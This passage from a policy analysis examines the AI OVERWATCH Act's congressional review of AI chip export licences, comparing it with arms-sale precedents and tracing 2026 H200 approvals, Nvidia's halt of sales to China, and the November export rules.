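H.R. 6875 and Mast's June amendment also give Congress only 30 days after receiving the papers to enact the resolution. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he took all ten days and then vetoed the resolution, both chambers would need to have passed it by about the eighteenth day and would have to override the veto almost immediately. Congress could still pass a law after the deadline, but BIS could already have issued the licence.

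### Why the fast-track rules matter

Most measures introduced in Congress never get a vote, but the arms-sale law gives senators a way to force one. The Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report on a resolution. After that, any senator who supports the resolution can ask the full Senate to take it from the committee, and debate on that request can last no more than an hour. Debate on the resolution itself can last no more than ten hours, and senators cannot amend it. A simple majority can therefore get a final vote even if the chairman and the party leaders object.

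H.R. 6875 borrows these rules, which refer to the Foreign Relations Committee, but it sends the licence papers to the Banking Committee. The bill does not say which committee would have the ten days, so the Senate's parliamentarian would probably have to advise.

The House rules are weaker, both for arms sales and in H.R. 6875. A resolution gets priority only after a committee has reported it, and the law provides no special way to force it out of committee. Members can normally bypass a committee with a petition signed by 218 of them, but only after a measure has been there for 30 legislative days. Because the House does not meet every day, that wait alone would be longer than the review. The Foreign Affairs chairman could therefore block a resolution by doing nothing. Gregory Meeks, the likely next chairman, would be more willing to act. In January 2021 he introduced two resolutions against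 weapons transfers to Saudi Arabia.

The June amendment omits the fast-track rules. Without them, the Senate Banking chairman could ignore a resolution, and even if it reached the floor, 41 senators could prevent a vote. If the final defence bill gives Congress the power to block licences, whether Congress can use it will depend largely on whether the bill also includes these rules.

### The record on arms sales

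Members of Congress introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales between 1974 and May 2022, of which 172 were concurrent and 102 were joint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022). None permanently blocked a sale. Only 25 concerned sales that a company makes under licence, the closest equivalent to a chip sale. Giroti (2026) wrote in *Made in the U.S.A*, a note in the Georgetown Law Journal, that Congress had still never successfully used its power to block a sale.

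Congress came closest to stopping an arms sale in 1986, two months after it rewrote the review procedure. On 8 April, Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for shoulder-fired Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 on 6 May, and the House by 356 to 62 the next day. Before *Chadha*, majorities in both chambers could have stopped the sale, though some members might have voted differently if they had known their vote was final.

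Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May and promised the same day to drop the Stingers from the sale. On 5 June the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of two-thirds, so the Sidewinders and Harpoons went to Saudi Arabia. At least seven senators who had opposed the sale in May did not vote to override.

The timing would also have been a problem under the chip bill. Both chambers had voted by day 29, but the veto came on day 43 and the override vote on day 58. BIS could have issued a chip licence four weeks before the override vote.

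In May 2019 Trump's secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared an emergency so that 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan could proceed without the usual wait. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 in June. The House passed three of them in July, Trump vetoed those three a week later, and the Senate failed to override him. The chip bill would not let him skip the wait by declaring an emergency, but he could still veto a resolution against a sale.

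One joint resolution did become law, in 1985. It delayed a major sale to Jordan until at least early 1986, and President Reagan had accepted the delay.

The record may make the chip review look weaker than it would be. Most of the disputed arms sales were to countries the United States regarded as partners, so presidents could argue that blocking the sales would damage an alliance. A Chinese cloud company would have fewer supporters in Congress. But the 1986 resolution failed even with support from more than three-quarters of the senators who voted.

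### What notice and delay can change

Supporters can reply that counting blocked sales is the wrong test, because a review process that deters presidents from proposing sales Congress would oppose would have few to block. The Congressional Research Service finds that congressional opposition has changed the timing and contents of some arms sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Nobody can count the sales that presidents never proposed, so the size of this deterrent effect is uncertain.

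Reagan's concession on the Stingers is good evidence that pressure from Congress can lead a president to make concessions on a sale. In 1981, he also made written commitments to Congress about the surveillance aircraft for Saudi Arabia. The House had voted against that sale by 301 to 111, and the Senate then let it through by 52 to 48. Congress later made delivery conditional on his certifying that the commitments had been met.

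Both concessions came when Reagan was in danger of losing a vote. They are therefore better evidence that Congress could win concessions under H.R. 6875, which has fast-track rules, than under a bill that let leaders prevent a vote. S. 4456 only requires notice, so any pressure on the administration would come from embarrassment.

A planned sale of eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan collapsed in 2016, even though a resolution against it had failed. Members of Congress objected to subsidising the purchase, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer expired. Congress controlled that subsidy, but it would have no similar control over a chip sale because Chinese companies pay for their own chips.

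For chips, review would most likely affect the choice of buyers. Because BIS would have to defend each sale to two committees, an official might reject a company with known military links, or approve a smaller order, to avoid a fight. Review would have less effect if the president had already publicly committed to a sale, as Trump did with the H200.

### The review and the ban

The ban on restricted chips in S. 4456 and the June amendment requires BIS to refuse every licence for a Blackwell-class chip, and Congress does not have to vote again. The chips therefore stay in the United States if Congress does nothing, whereas under the review they go to China unless Congress acts.

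A president with the support of 34 senators can protect an H200 licence from congressional review, but to repeal the ban he would normally need 60 senators and a majority of the House. Without those votes, he would have to wait until BIS could change the technical definitions or, if the ban has an end date, until it expired.

The ban therefore limits a president much more than the review does, because it would stop a future change of policy that the review could only delay. Its immediate effect would be small, since BIS already refuses to license Blackwells for China. Mast's own comparison to weapons also supports a ban. He told the Ripon Society that he would not sell China a fighter jet or an Abrams tank, and the United States prevents those sales with an arms embargo rather than a 30-day review.

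If the final text lets the ban expire after 18 months, Blackwells would presumably still count as covered chips. Their sale would then be subject to congressional review, which is a weaker control than the ban.

### Who should control export policy

In Lawfare, Khawam describes the bill as part of a larger struggle between Congress and the president over export policy. Congress's power over foreign trade covers the ban. The review avoids the defect that the Supreme Court found in *Chadha* because Congress would block a licence by passing a law that the president could sign or veto. The waiting period is also lawful. The *Chadha* opinion distinguished legislative vetoes from laws that require officials to report a decision and wait before it takes effect, a type of law the Court had upheld in 1941.

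A president could still object that Congress should not interfere in diplomacy case by case. That objection to the review is fairly weak, because he keeps the final decision unless two-thirds of both chambers vote against him. He has more reason to object to the ban, which takes the decision away from him, but the ban would be a general rule of the kind legislatures normally set.

A deadlocked Congress cannot pass a resolution to block a sale, so BIS can issue the licence when the wait ends. The Washington Examiner article's warning that the bill would add "legislative gridlock" to export controls is therefore backwards for the review. Gridlock would help keep only the ban in place.

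Congress could have a real veto if the law required it to approve each sale. Giroti proposes this for arms exports, with a joint resolution of approval. A sale would then need majorities in both chambers, and either chamber could stop it by doing nothing. Approval would be a law, so the requirement should be constitutional under *Chadha*. But Congress might have to vote on about 100 chip licences a year, and at that volume the complaint about gridlock would be justified.

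## Whether the bill shaped chip export policy in 2026

The AI OVERWATCH Act seems to have had little direct effect on American chip exports in 2026. While it was pending, BIS approved the sale of nearly 880,000 H200-class chips to Chinese companies, and Beijing did more than Washington to keep those chips out of China. The administration tightened other controls in November, but the Huang scandal explains the timing better than the bill. The strongest argument that the bill mattered is that it was one of three chip bills in the defence package, which gave Commerce and Nvidia a reason to show they could act without new legislation.

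### The licences for 879,868 chips

Most of what the public knows about H200 licences comes from records that Mast released on 19 November. They cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, from December 2025 to May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

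BIS therefore approved about 26 percent of the chips that companies asked for. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly". The H200 rule's cap may be a better explanation. Khawam had estimated that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, so BIS may have approved about as many chips as its rule permitted. If all the approved chips had reached China, their combined computing power would have roughly matched Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

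Four of the approved buyers are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military:

- Tencent and its subsidiaries, 150,000 chips
- Alibaba, 75,000
- Baidu, 43,000
- the carmaker BYD, 4,000

Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total. McGuire called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the records show approvals, not deliveries. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, notes that some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. That timing does not explain the approvals for Tencent, which the Defense Department first listed in January 2025.

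The records also raise doubts about the information BIS received. Nvidia and AMD described the danger of diversion as "low" in all of their applications, according to the committee. Yet Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that both had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved" sales involving them, so he apparently could not tell from the records whether it had.

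Commerce replied that it had followed the January rule, which imposed extra security requirements on applicants. BIS said it consulted several other agencies on its decisions.

### How the committee could publish the records

The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence applications confidential because they contain commercial secrets, such as customers and quantities. A congressional committee can still publish them if it decides withholding them would be against the national interest. The committee's announcement says Mast used this power, but Inquisitr reports that the members voted on it. Mast called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

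The release weakens one argument for the AI OVERWATCH Act, because Congress could already obtain and publicise licence records. But the committee published these records about six months after the last approvals they cover, whereas the bill would send the papers to Congress at least 30 days before BIS issued a licence. If the committee had learned in the spring about the order for Tencent, or about Maginfra, it could have objected while BIS could still refuse.

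### How many chips reached China

Very few of the approved chips arrived in the first half of the year. On 11 May the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Reuters reported that month that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s but that Nvidia had delivered none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but had been "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each.

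Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. It would be 60,000 at $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer B300, or 120,000 at half that price. On those assumptions, the quarter's sales were between 7 and 14 percent of the chips that BIS had approved.

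The main obstacle was Beijing, which was still trying to reduce Chinese dependence on American chips. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports into the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already passed the American controls.

The Reuters figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, they would cost $12 billion, five times what Nvidia said it had sold in the quarter. The company also describes its H200 shipments as "limited". Nvidia may not yet have recorded some of the sales, or the Reuters figure may be too high. Either way, BIS had approved far more chips than Beijing let in.

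### Why Nvidia stopped selling H200s

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

Beijing's restrictions are the most likely reason Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China. If customers could not bring hundreds of thousands of chips from Hong Kong into the mainland, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Politics may have mattered too, because Kress spoke five days after Huang resigned, when any sale to China would have attracted criticism. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, the new board chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He did not mention any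 particular bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a poor explanation for the halt. The bill had not become law, and BIS had not withdrawn the licences. A company that expected Congress to cancel its licences would normally try to ship as much as possible first.

### The November controls

The administration acted twice in November, each time under existing law.

The first measure dealt with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. BIS announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Under the main test, as explained in the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo.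 "Significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million. An H200 scores 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but largely exempts American companies' own facilities there if the exporter reports the transaction. This exemption resembles the one for trusted American companies in the earlier texts of the bill.

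Remote access to chips abroad may matter more than H200 sales. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong brought in about 9.5 percent of Nvidia's revenue. If that share is for the latest quarter, and revenue was at least as high as in the quarter to July, these customers spent over $9 billion, nearly four times the licensed Hopper sales. Nvidia has not said how much of the rest went to data centres abroad. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, wrote that the company had done nothing to calm concern about Asian data centres that serve Chinese AI laboratories.

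On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the Huang affair, and six related firms to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Three of the seven are in Malaysia, three in Singapore and one in Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Anyone sending them goods covered by American export rules, which include far more than AI chips, now needs a licence, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that the firms had diverted anything. Megaspeed says it conducted "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

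### The investigations and the Lutnick subpoena

The Justice and Commerce departments are investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips illegally sent them on to China, Nash reports. Singapore is also still investigating Megaspeed, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). American authorities have subpoenaed Nvidia in criminal smuggling cases as a witness, not as the focus of the inquiries, EconoTimes reports in *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

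Commerce's own conduct also became an issue. Some administration officials believed that Howard Lutnick was delaying action against Megaspeed, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Scott Bessent publicly suggested the same, saying that the Treasury and other departments had agreed to blacklist the company but that Commerce "has the pen". Lutnick had also received a highly classified memo warning about Huang's relationship.

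On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick by voice vote, with no audible opposition. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had pushed for it. If Lutnick does not appear on 17 December, Tim Scott can issue the subpoena without another vote. Lotz and Pantazi call the scandal one of the few issues on which congressional Republicans have broadly defied Trump.

At the same hearing, Andy Kim said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified to having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before their release. Kim said Teter had also shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If that is right, Nvidia could influence the rules more directly than the sponsors of a pending bill could.

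### Whether the bill restrained H200 licences

Mast's bill was mainly a response to H200 sales, so its influence should be easiest to see there. Supporters could argue that the 42 to 2 committee vote in January made BIS more cautious, and that this is why officials took months and rejected most of what companies requested.

The records only weakly support the claim that the bill shaped export policy. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips, most of them probably after the vote, since the rule allowing case-by-case approvals had taken effect only six days earlier. The largest order that the committee highlighted was for Tencent, whose designation as a military company was the sort of problem that the bill's certifications addressed. If BIS had been worried about Congress, it would have had good reason to refuse that order or keep it small. The bill may have made some officials more cautious, but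 the approvals suggest that its effect was small.

### The H200 rule and the GAIN AI Act

BIS announced the H200 rule on 13 January, eight days before the markup, so the committee's vote cannot have shaped it. The bill could have, because Mast had introduced it almost four weeks before the announcement, and both the bill and the rule were meant to protect American buyers and keep the chips from China's military. But BIS needed a rule anyway to carry out Trump's decision of 8 December, and no public evidence links any condition in the rule to Mast's bill.

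The BIS rule's influence on the bill is easier to show than the bill's influence on the rule. The committee added its ban on the most powerful chips after BIS had published the rule, and later versions of the bill set the threshold at 21,000, the same figure as in the rule.

Senator Jim Banks's office says the H200 rule incorporated the "core principles" of an older bill, his GAIN AI Act, which negotiators had dropped the month before. The timing is consistent with that claim, and the rule shares the act's main aim of protecting supplies for American customers.

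The act, however, would have given American customers the first chance to buy, whereas under the rule they depend on the exporter's promise not to make them wait and on BIS checking that promise. The act would also have covered every country under an American arms embargo, while the rule's new conditions apply to China and Macau.

Much of the rule, including the checks on remote users and the laboratory tests, has no obvious source in the GAIN AI Act. Holding the tests in the United States may have been meant to raise revenue, because the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China.

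Banks' claim is therefore a reasonable description of one part of the rule. It is plausible but unproven as an explanation of why BIS wrote that part. The White House had just worked to defeat his act, and putting a milder version of it into a rule would have been an easy way to answer the senators who had voted for it. But any official planning to sell scarce chips to China would have expected complaints from American customers, with or without Banks. His office made the claim in July, when it wanted Trump to see the new bill as an extension of his own policy.

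### The continued bar on Blackwell sales

The bill cannot have caused the bar on Blackwells, because Trump had left them out of his H200 decision ten days before Mast introduced H.R. 6875.

The bill might have helped keep in place the policy of refusing Blackwell sales to China. After January, a president who licensed the chips would have defied a nearly unanimous House committee and strengthened the case for a statutory ban. This argument is reasonable, but it only matters if the administration would otherwise have allowed the sales, and there is no public sign that it came close to doing so in 2026. Officials had their own reasons to refuse. Even David Sacks, who attacked the bill, had opposed selling China the best chips. Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s also made it less clear what the United States would gain from a further concession.

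### Whether Congress prompted the November rule

The remote-access rule was in preparation before the chip bills reached their final negotiations. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* said the rule could help the department answer its critics. The rule probably did not come from the AI OVERWATCH Act, because the bill's full texts up to June did little about renting chips abroad. The December terms do address the practice, but they came after the rule. The bill may have followed BIS again, as it had with the 21,000 threshold.

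Congress as a whole probably did affect the timing of the rule. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as coming amid concern about smuggling and predictions of intense congressional oversight. BIS announced it the same day Bessent argued on television against new legislation. A new rule made it easier to argue that the three bills were unnecessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that Bessent's department, the Treasury, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and the wording fits reports of a quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. It also suggests that the White House wanted credit for acting quickly.

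The blacklisting of Megaspeed can be explained without the bill. It came two weeks after Huang confirmed his relationship with one of the company's former executives, and after the administration's internal dispute over whether to list the company had become public.

### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November Nvidia said it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

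Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025. Before Huang resigned, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers already had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The November announcement turned a condition of partnership in one region into a requirement for a class of customers abroad.

Nvidia said it would use its Fleet Intelligence tool to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The Chip Security Act, with its location checks, is much closer to that purpose than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which has little to do with it. The Chip Security Act had been in the Senate's defence package since July. Nvidia was also preparing to apply the new remote-access rule worldwide, which it could hardly do without knowing where its chips were.

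The scandal best explains the timing of the announcement, because Huang was due to face Mast's and Moolenaar's committees the next day. But the announcement also included a change of position directly relevant to the AI OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia said that Congress and the administration should decide which chips could go to countries of concern and how many, and that it had "confidence in Congress" to set those limits. It also supported giving the remote-access rules a basis in law. In January, Huang had said that one enforcement authority, Commerce, was plenty. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that described the overhaul as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia did not endorse the bill by name, and it gave up very little by changing its position because it had already stopped selling the H200s that a congressional review would cover.
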